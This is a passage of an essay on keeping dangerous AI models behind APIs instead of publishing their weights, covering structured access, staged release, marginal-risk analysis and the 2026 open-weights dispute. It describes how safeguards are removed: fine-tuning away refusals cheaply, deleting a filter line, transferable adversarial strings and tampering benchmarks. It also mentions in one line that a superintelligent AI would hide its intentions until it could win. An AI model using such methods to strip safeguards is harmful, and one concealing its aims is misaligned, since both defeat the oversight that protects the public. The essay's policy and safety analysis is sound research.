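# Keeping dangerous AI behind an API: the gatekeeper model of AI safety and its assumptions

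## What it means to keep an AI model behind an API

The gatekeeper model of AI safety is the view that AI systems with dangerous capabilities should stay on the servers of trusted providers, who decide who may use them and for what. Its proponents think that publishing such systems for anyone to download is riskier, and they worry most about help with hacking and with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) restate the case for restriction and report that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most capable models closed, while Nvidia, a chip maker, and Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, favour openness.

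### What a download gives away

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. To run a model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and gets a prediction of the next word. Anyone who has the file, a description of how the weights fit together, and enough hardware can run the model and change its weights.

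A developer that wants other people to use its model can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, or keep them private. Developers that keep them private usually offer an API (application programming interface). A user's program sends a request over the internet, and the developer's servers, where the weights stay, run the model and send back the answer.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that this term covers both models with only some components public, usually the weights and architecture, and models published with their training data and code. The difference matters little for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

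Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can run it in private, so the developer can't monitor their requests or ban them. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language or a company's way of writing, but it can also remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, which fine-tuning can undo. Others are separate filters that check requests and answers, which a person running their own copy can leave out.

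Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also keep the copy permanently. If the developer discovers a year later that the model is better at designing viruses than anyone had thought, it can withdraw the model only from its own servers. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore calls open-weight release irreversible and places the critical boundary between open and closed at the point where the weights become public. A provider that keeps the weights private can still update its filters, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. Toh and Jain add that a developer tests one particular model before release, but outsiders can fine-tune that model, merge it with others or build it into an agent that uses tools, and the original tests reveal little about the results.

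Irene Solaiman notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that large models don't fit on ordinary personal computers. Many downloaders therefore have to rent machines or rely on a company that hosts the model for them. An API can also offer fine-tuning, but the provider runs the training on its own servers, so it can inspect the examples and refuse or delete the result. API access and downloadable models differ more in who has final control over the model than in what a user can do with it on a given day.

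### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave this arrangement a name and a theory. The developer controls how users interact with the system, to keep them from doing harm with it, deliberately or by accident, and from getting around the controls by altering the system or building a similar one. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order. The laboratory keeps the printer, screens each order for anything that could go into a weapon, and provides customers with the DNA they need for research.

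Shevlane calls the limits on direct use of an AI system "use controls". They determine who may use the system, for what purpose and under what conditions. Software-level controls are built into the system itself, for instance through its training. Procedural controls are built into the steps a user goes through to get access. If a developer doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses, it could use a software-level control and remove medical text from the training data. It could also use a procedural control, vetting applicants and turning away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Vetting keeps the model's medical knowledge available to people who want it for something else, but it can fail because applicants can lie about their plans.

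Use controls do little good if the user can remove them, so Shevlane adds "modification and reproduction controls". If a developer builds a careful system but publishes everything, including the training code, a user can retrain the model to learn an ability the developer deliberately left out, or rerun the training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Vetting also fails, because anyone who has the system can pass it on to people nobody vetted. The developer therefore has to keep the weights and training code private and protect its servers from theft. It also has to watch for distillation, in which a user collects a model's answers and trains an imitation on them. Limiting each customer's requests slows this down.

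Shevlane reviews several attempts to build these controls into a downloaded model. One method adds extra weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but ruin it if anyone alters them. Another encrypts the weights so that the model works properly only for a user with a secret key. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need this kind of protection because they can't count on an internet connection. But Shevlane judges local control hard to achieve, because the software runs on the user's own machine, where the developer can't see what happens.

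An AI model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and with the right computer they can use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Publishing the file gives people both, while an API lets them use the tool without getting the file. Earlier debate about responsible publication in AI had mostly been about which information to release and which to withhold. Shevlane wants developers to ask instead how to structure access to the technology, which gives them options that no decision about publishing can provide, such as watching how people use the tool and changing the rules later.

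Shevlane discusses two of the arrangement's drawbacks. The first is that outside researchers can't examine the inner workings of a model they don't have. In some cases they could send the developer a program to do the analysis, and the developer could run it and send back the results. The second is that structured access leaves a great deal of power with the developer. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

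### Why withholding part of a model does not work

Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" where a developer can publish most of a model and hold back only the dangerous part. Selective disclosure works for facts. For example, a government can announce how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts about them private. Knowledge of how to do something is different, because the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. Anyone who has enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything.

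Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe training it on 147 million conversations from Reddit. They had filtered out a lot of offensive language, but the model still produced some. So they published the weights and the training code but held back the decoder, the code that generates text, "owing to occasional toxic outputs". The decoder's job is simple. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the decoder picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

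Microsoft offered DialoGPT for download without the decoder needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could get all of the model's output, including insults. A substitute must have been easy to find, since DialoGPT shares GPT-2's design, runs on a public software library and comes with a paper that names the standard method for picking words. Shevlane allows that people willing to go to this trouble may be more responsible than average, but that is a very rough way to choose users. Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration website, where the chatbot had controls on toxic language. Microsoft thus acted as a gatekeeper on a small scale, but the controls did not apply to people who downloaded the model.

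I think the example is weaker than the argument it supports, because DialoGPT's missing piece was so cheap to replace.

Withholding a component would protect much better if rebuilding it took months and millions of dollars. Structured access relies on this kind of difficulty, since a provider that keeps its weights is betting that others can't easily produce their own. The argument is therefore strongest where substitutes are easy to get.

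Shevlane has two further objections to selective disclosure that apply even when the missing piece is costly. A developer can't take information back after learning that it was dangerous. Recipients can also pass it on, so information shared with a trusted few may end up reaching everyone.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, holding back the larger ones for fear of misuse, such as the mass production of fake news. It released the three larger sizes one at a time over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, unless its research partners' findings or malicious use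 of the previous size changed its mind. Neither did, and it released the full model in November. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" at the time, but conceded that it couldn't know of every threat and that motivated people could build such models without its help.

Shevlane classes the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure, though it looks like an early case of gatekeeping. OpenAI released smaller versions first, but limiting size is a crude way to prevent misuse because it makes a model worse at all writing, not just fake news. People could also modify the versions they had downloaded. Once OpenAI had released the largest version, it could no longer act on anything it learned.

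When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and gave approved users access through an API. Shevlane acknowledges that its motives were partly commercial, but the API also let OpenAI distinguish between uses, which it could not do by choosing what size of model to release. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane also lists targeted political advertising among the banned uses and describes how OpenAI could monitor customers and cut off those who broke the rules.

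The controls could be fairly specific. OpenAI was wary of open-ended chatbots but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. A company could build such a bot by putting a few examples before each customer's question, showing mathematics questions being answered and a question about a presidential election being politely refused. GPT-3 would then tend to continue the pattern. Because the examples passed through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could in theory notice if the company later made them less restrictive.

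An API still lets some information out. Solaiman reports that outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models just by sending requests with a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI.

### Between closed and open

Solaiman places these cases on a gradient with six levels, drawn from the generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples from Solaiman |
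|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement and selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app, usually for simple requests and answers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
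| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

More openness makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. The gatekeeper model occupies the hosted and API levels, and the gradient helps distinguish it from three policies that are easy to confuse with it.

Keeping a model secret is at the closed end of the range of release options. Criminals without access can't use the model, but neither can anyone else outside the company, and outside researchers can't look for its faults. Gatekeepers want people to use the model, so they need rules about who can use it and how.

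Staged release restricts access to a model only until the developer publishes its weights. GPT-2, for example, went through several stages and ended up available for download. A leak can end the restriction earlier than planned. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A provider that never intends to publish its weights faces the same risk of leaks, but does not plan to give up control.

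A restrictive licence lets people have a model's weights but forbids certain uses. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both came with a Responsible AI License. Solaiman observes that such licences are hard to enforce on downloaded models, because the owner can't fully monitor what people do and going to court takes time and money. A licence may well restrain a company with assets to lose, but it probably won't stop an anonymous person already planning a crime. Shevlane leaves licences out of the theory but notes that developers could combine them with structured access.

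Some developers also limit who may download a model. Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier, since an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague, though it slows the model's spread.

### One model, two versions

By late 2026, gatekeeping only partly resembled the system GPT-3's early users knew. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The current version of each, 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply to use it. Both start at the same price.

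When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Mythos and Fable perform almost identically on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

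Shevlane's categories fit this product closely. The classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests, are software-level use controls, and the application process for Mythos is a procedural one. Anthropic also described a reproduction control when it launched the first Fable and Mythos pair in June 2026, saying that requests that looked like distillation attempts would also go to a weaker model. It keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse spread across many requests.

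The split is also finer than the two names suggest, because what a customer can get from the weights now depends a good deal on who Anthropic thinks the customer is. In June, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for a small group of defenders and planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Since October, the *Cyber Verification Program* has offered vetted users three levels of access, covering Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

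A provider can also cut off all access to a model behind an API, which nobody can do once people have downloaded the model. Anthropic did this after the June launch, when it suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later restored both, with Mythos 5 returning for a set of US organisations once the US government had approved.

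## The argument that open release is riskier, premise by premise

The developer's loss of control over a downloaded model is a good reason to think open release riskier, but it isn't enough to justify the gatekeeper model. That also depends on what criminals can already do, what rival developers publish next, and how well the provider does its job. Written out in full, the argument has eight premises:

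1. The model would add serious harm beyond what people can already do with existing tools.
2. Safeguards on weights that anyone can download will not hold.
3. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can detect and block misuse.
4. The provider can still let legitimate users through.
5. The provider keeps sole possession, so nobody steals, leaks or copies the model.
6. No unguarded equivalent appears soon.
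7. The delay that restriction buys is worth having.
8. The gatekeeper uses its power acceptably.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument has two conclusions. The first, about risk, is that publishing this model would lead to more serious misuse than keeping it behind an API. The second, about policy, is that the developer should therefore keep it there.

The conclusion that open release is riskier depends on premises 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. If the model adds no serious harm, there is nothing for restricted access to prevent. If safeguards held on downloaded weights, a download would be nearly as safe as an API. And if the provider can't recognise misuse, someone steals the weights, or a rival publishes an equally capable model the same week, people who want to do harm will get help anyway.

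None of these premises has to be perfectly true. A provider that blocks half of all misuse still prevents some harm, and one that loses control of its weights after two years has still had two years of protection. But the shortfalls compound, because each gives some misusers a way around the other protections.

Premise 7 matters because premise 6 is true only temporarily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Restriction therefore usually delays misuse, and its defenders have to explain why the delay is useful. If no equivalent open-weight model ever appeared, restriction would prevent the harm and the argument would not need premise 7.

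The argument about risk doesn't depend on premises 4 and 8. A provider that turned away every biologist would still keep its model from bioterrorists, and so would one that used its position to crush competitors. These premises concern the drawbacks of gatekeeping, and the policy conclusion depends on their being true enough that the drawbacks don't outweigh the misuse prevented. Premise 4 is also the main reason to prefer gatekeeping to plain secrecy.

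### Three asymmetries

People who call open release inherently riskier usually have three differences in mind: nobody can undo a release, the developer can't monitor use, and users can remove the safeguards.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that release is irreversible, as companies that sell closed models do. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI took account of this irreversibility by releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and it could have stopped at any stage before the last. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through an API, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

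Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people can go on sharing a model's file directly with one another even if websites take it down. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues note in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer also can't make anyone install a version that fixes a flaw, and that someone exploiting the flaw has every reason not to.

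Without monitoring, the developer can't trace an incident back to its source. Some monitoring is still possible after open release, because companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they serve and could cooperate with the developer. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse seen in similar models behind APIs, but concede that these don't make up for the missing monitoring.

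Seger and colleagues report that users could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning a model to undo its trained refusals takes more work, though an attacker can get the model itself to write the harmful training examples. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering. One capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish the model for everyone else, so other attackers need less skill. Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same method worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

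Open and closed models differ less sharply in practice. The largest open-weight models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues think the added risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced misusers. Fine-tuning a closed model through an API can also override its refusals.

Still, even an open-weight developer accepts that these asymmetries justify a stricter standard for open models. A provider can tolerate a somewhat dangerous capability in a model behind an API because screening and monitoring reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a model meant for download should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They would also judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do through fine-tuning.

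The asymmetries directly support premise 2. They only partly support premise 3, since they show that a provider can watch its users and cut them off, but not that it will catch the right ones. They are irrelevant to premises 1 and 6.

### One attacker may be enough

A restriction that lets a few people through may still be useful against fraud, but it would be much less useful against a technology with which one person could kill millions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

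Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery, and before long any science student could have made it too. Governments could hardly have prevented people from building bombs by removing all the world's glass and batteries.

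Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups before they act, or work together to solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

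The vulnerability most relevant to publishing AI models is what Bostrom calls Type-1, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one such group has to succeed.

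This affects how good a gatekeeper has to be. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one willing person to cause devastation with a future technology, or a hundred, or ten thousand, so Bostrom gives each order of magnitude roughly equal weight. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is unlikely to bring it below the number needed. By the same reasoning, a provider that turned away half of all would-be mass murderers would reduce the risk of catastrophe only a little. With ransomware, each attack does its own damage, so turning away half of the attackers would prevent about half of the harm.

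Bostrom recommends something close to a gatekeeper for biology. Rather than let anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order. But he presents this as partial protection against some black balls. Restricting materials works poorly once they are widely available, and censorship is "at best a stopgap measure" because other people will rediscover the information. Restriction can still help for a while. A dangerous technology may need specialised equipment for its first few years, and screening the people who work with it could give others time to prepare something more lasting. On Bostrom's account, the argument therefore depends heavily on premise 7. Lasting protection from every black ball of this type would require worldwide surveillance, and he says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance, which he considers well known.

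Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage and says he has yet to see a data series that shows it. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. Both points seem fair. The hypothesis shows that premise 1 could be overwhelmingly true of some technology, but someone has to test a given AI model to learn whether it is true of that model.

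### The most optimistic developer decides

A dangerous release can happen even if every developer means well and nearly all judge it unwise. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why with a simple model that applies to publishing weights.

Suppose that *N* developers each have a similar model and wonder whether to publish it. Publication has some true value to the world, *V*, which nobody knows. Each developer's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and each publishes if its estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, all of them ought to hold back, but one that makes a large enough error will publish. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. Each developer correctly holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), so if the errors are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is

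1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful release has *V* = −1, a single developer publishes it by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises to about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. No developer in this model is reckless or biased. The developer with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them, and the others can't correct a mistake because nobody can undo a release.

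A developer can allow for this on its own by asking what publication would be worth if every other developer had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, a developer that knows it is one of four should publish only if its estimate of publication's value exceeds 1, or one standard deviation. The developers could also vote or follow a common rule. Bostrom and colleagues' "principle of conformity" is the general advice to be less ready to act alone in such situations.

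"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" raises an awkward objection to its own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first polled colleagues with the same security clearance. Giving every member of a group a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A rule that let any one of ten authorities block a release would therefore keep too many harmless models closed.

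Real developers differ from those in the model. They read many of the same test results, so their errors probably overlap, which weakens the curse. They also earn money or prestige from releasing models, which likely makes the curse worse. The curse also creates a problem for the gatekeeper model it is used to support. If one optimist among ten is enough for a release, nine developers that keep their weights private may achieve little. The argument therefore favours rules that bind every developer over restraint by one company, and it is a reason to doubt premise 6.

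### Models too risky to publish at first

Seger and colleagues applied these worries to AI in 2023. They focused on "highly capable" models, which perform well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as people or better. They avoided the usual term "frontier models" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen well behind the best may still be able to help someone make a weapon.

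Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the level needed for the most extreme harms, but they considered it prudent to prepare for the next generation. Anthropic had reported that year that a language model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could, that the effect was probably small, and that it could become substantial in two or three years. Open-source software has a good safety record, but Seger and colleagues didn't expect it to carry over to AI models, partly because flaws in a model are harder to fix than bugs in a program.

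Their conclusion is more limited than the gatekeeper model. They conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but may become safe to publish as society's defences improve. In the meantime, developers could share them in stages or give researchers and auditors special access. This position relies mostly on premise 1, because the case for restricting a model depends on how dangerous that model is.

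### What a model adds to existing risk

Kapoor and colleagues offer the most careful way to test premise 1. They ask about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
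4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right, but on their own they don't show that open models increased the risk. In biology, for example, Gopal and colleagues (2023) found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Two later studies, by Mouton and colleagues (2024) and Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), found that language models didn't significantly improve people's access to such information compared with the internet.

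The framework doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in February 2024 and reached opposite verdicts:

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Online platforms take known images down |
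| What open models add | No known case of criminals succeeding with one | Non-experts can make images of a specific person, with documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Several workable approaches | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The finding that open release adds little risk from software flaws rested on a lack of known cases and on the assumption that better models wouldn't tip the balance towards attackers. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander described AI systems as very good, perhaps superhuman, at hacking, and reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models and defences of its time, and this one is probably out of date.

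The framework also shows that a model can be more dangerous with open weights than behind an API without being dangerous. Let *B* be the harm from existing tools, *C* the harm if a developer offers a new model through an API, and *O* the harm if it publishes the weights. The three asymmetries give reason to think that *O* is larger than *C*. Premise 1 is the separate claim that *O* is much larger than *B*. Suppose criminals with existing tools carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and would carry out 101 if the new model were behind an API and 103 if its weights were public. Open release would then add three times as many attacks as the API would, but would raise the existing total by only 3%.

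Premise 1 also limits what a gatekeeper can achieve. Leaving aside the help a model gives defenders, offering it through an API won't reduce harm below *B*. The harm that gatekeeping prevents, *O* − *C*, therefore can't exceed the harm that open release adds, *O* − *B*. If open release would add almost no harm, even a perfect gatekeeper has little to prevent. If criminals easily get past the provider's safeguards, *C* is close to *O*, and gatekeeping prevents little even when the model is very dangerous. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

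Developers now use marginal risk in their own decisions. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight gpt-oss models, it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much risk they would add beyond existing technology, because it could do so little after publishing them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company compared them with both closed models and open ones already available, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse but tested the other open models as released. If anything, this comparison overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, because attackers could fine-tune the other models too.

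One weakness of this method is that every release raises the baseline for the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one over time. If ten successive models each raised the number of attacks by 3%, each release would look harmless, but together they would raise it by about a third. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also periodically review the cumulative trend. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

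The remaining question is who bears the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, accepts all three asymmetries but would permit powerful open models by default. It argues that governments should restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Restrictions based on speculative fears, it warns, could leave everyone renting essential technology from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that developers should open a model only on credible evidence that they can manage its risks. It adds that the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety.

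The irreversibility of open release somewhat favours the second view, since a developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later. But taken to an extreme, this reasoning would keep every model closed, because nobody can rule out all harm. It needs at least some evidence for premise 1, which tests can provide before release.

### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026 this became a public quarrel. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces it to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. On 24 July a large group of companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted on Microsoft's website.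 Nvidia, Meta and Amazon were among the signers, and Google and OpenAI, which held back at first, signed over the weekend. Anthropic didn't sign, and critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business.

The signers concede two of the three asymmetries outright. They write that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they don't think this justifies a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signers therefore accept most of the support for premise 2 but dispute premises 3, 5 and 8.

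Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which could happen whether or not the weights are public. His second is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thinks open models are "potentially" riskier because of the three asymmetries. But he argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the people planning such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

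Amodei asks instead for controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He agrees with the signers that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses, and give customers more control. He also agrees that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response to distillation. He disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. On the second point, he worries most about biology.

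The two sides hardly disagree about the asymmetries, and neither wants a ban. The signers would settle premise 1 by looking at "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to settle it before release. But Amodei doesn't say in his reply what should happen to a model that fails. If a failed test blocks publication, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on some open models, and if it doesn't, people could still download the dangerous ones. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signers sell the chips, hosting and software that people use with open ones.

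### The case for waiting

Scott Alexander accepts most of the worry about open weights but still advises against fighting them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observes that the public hates preparing for disasters and overreacts after they happen. Campaigning for early action therefore uses up a great deal of goodwill and usually fails, so it makes sense only where the first disaster to serve as a warning would come too late.

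A takeover by superintelligent AI meets this test, since a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it could win. Hacking fails it, because criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Alexander thinks bioterrorism fails it too, though he is less confident. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make the government panic and ban everything.

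A ban after the first small disaster could still work, even though it can't recall the models already in circulation. If abilities grow gradually, those models would only double an attacker's effectiveness, and the ban would come in time to stop the more dangerous ones. The plan fails if the first small disaster comes after the release of a really dangerous model. Alexander calls this the best counterargument, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack before such a model is released. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. But Bostrom's reasoning gives no assurance that small disasters come first. If a technology lets an average person kill a million people, he thinks it may be about as likely to let them kill ten million or a billion.

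Tests on closed models could also give warning. Alexander puts these models about six months ahead of the best open ones, so tests could reveal a dangerous ability before it appears in a model anyone can download. Governments would then have to act on a test result alone, before any disaster, and Alexander's advice to wait depends on the expectation that they won't.

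## Whether safeguards can hold on a model anyone can download

Premise 2, that safeguards on published weights won't hold, is plainly true of trained refusals, the safeguard most developers rely on. It is less clearly true of a model that never learned the dangerous material, and much recent research is about whether developers can build one.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text. It learns to refuse later, in a much shorter round of training on requests it should decline. This later training changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge mostly in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little training in the other direction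 removes the refusals, and the model doesn't have to relearn any biology.

Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning costs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to compromise the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even people who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals by accident. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports thousands of ready-made models without safeguards on Hugging Face, and hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

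Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion weights each, against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Larger size didn't protect Llama 3 in a smaller trial, where the version with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 and the version with 8 billion scored 0.83 under the same type of attack.

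Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models have a similar problem. Gomes goes too far in concluding that restricting downloads does not fix the more fundamental weakness, because the provider still controls an altered closed model even if attackers disguise their training examples.

### Training a model to resist tampering

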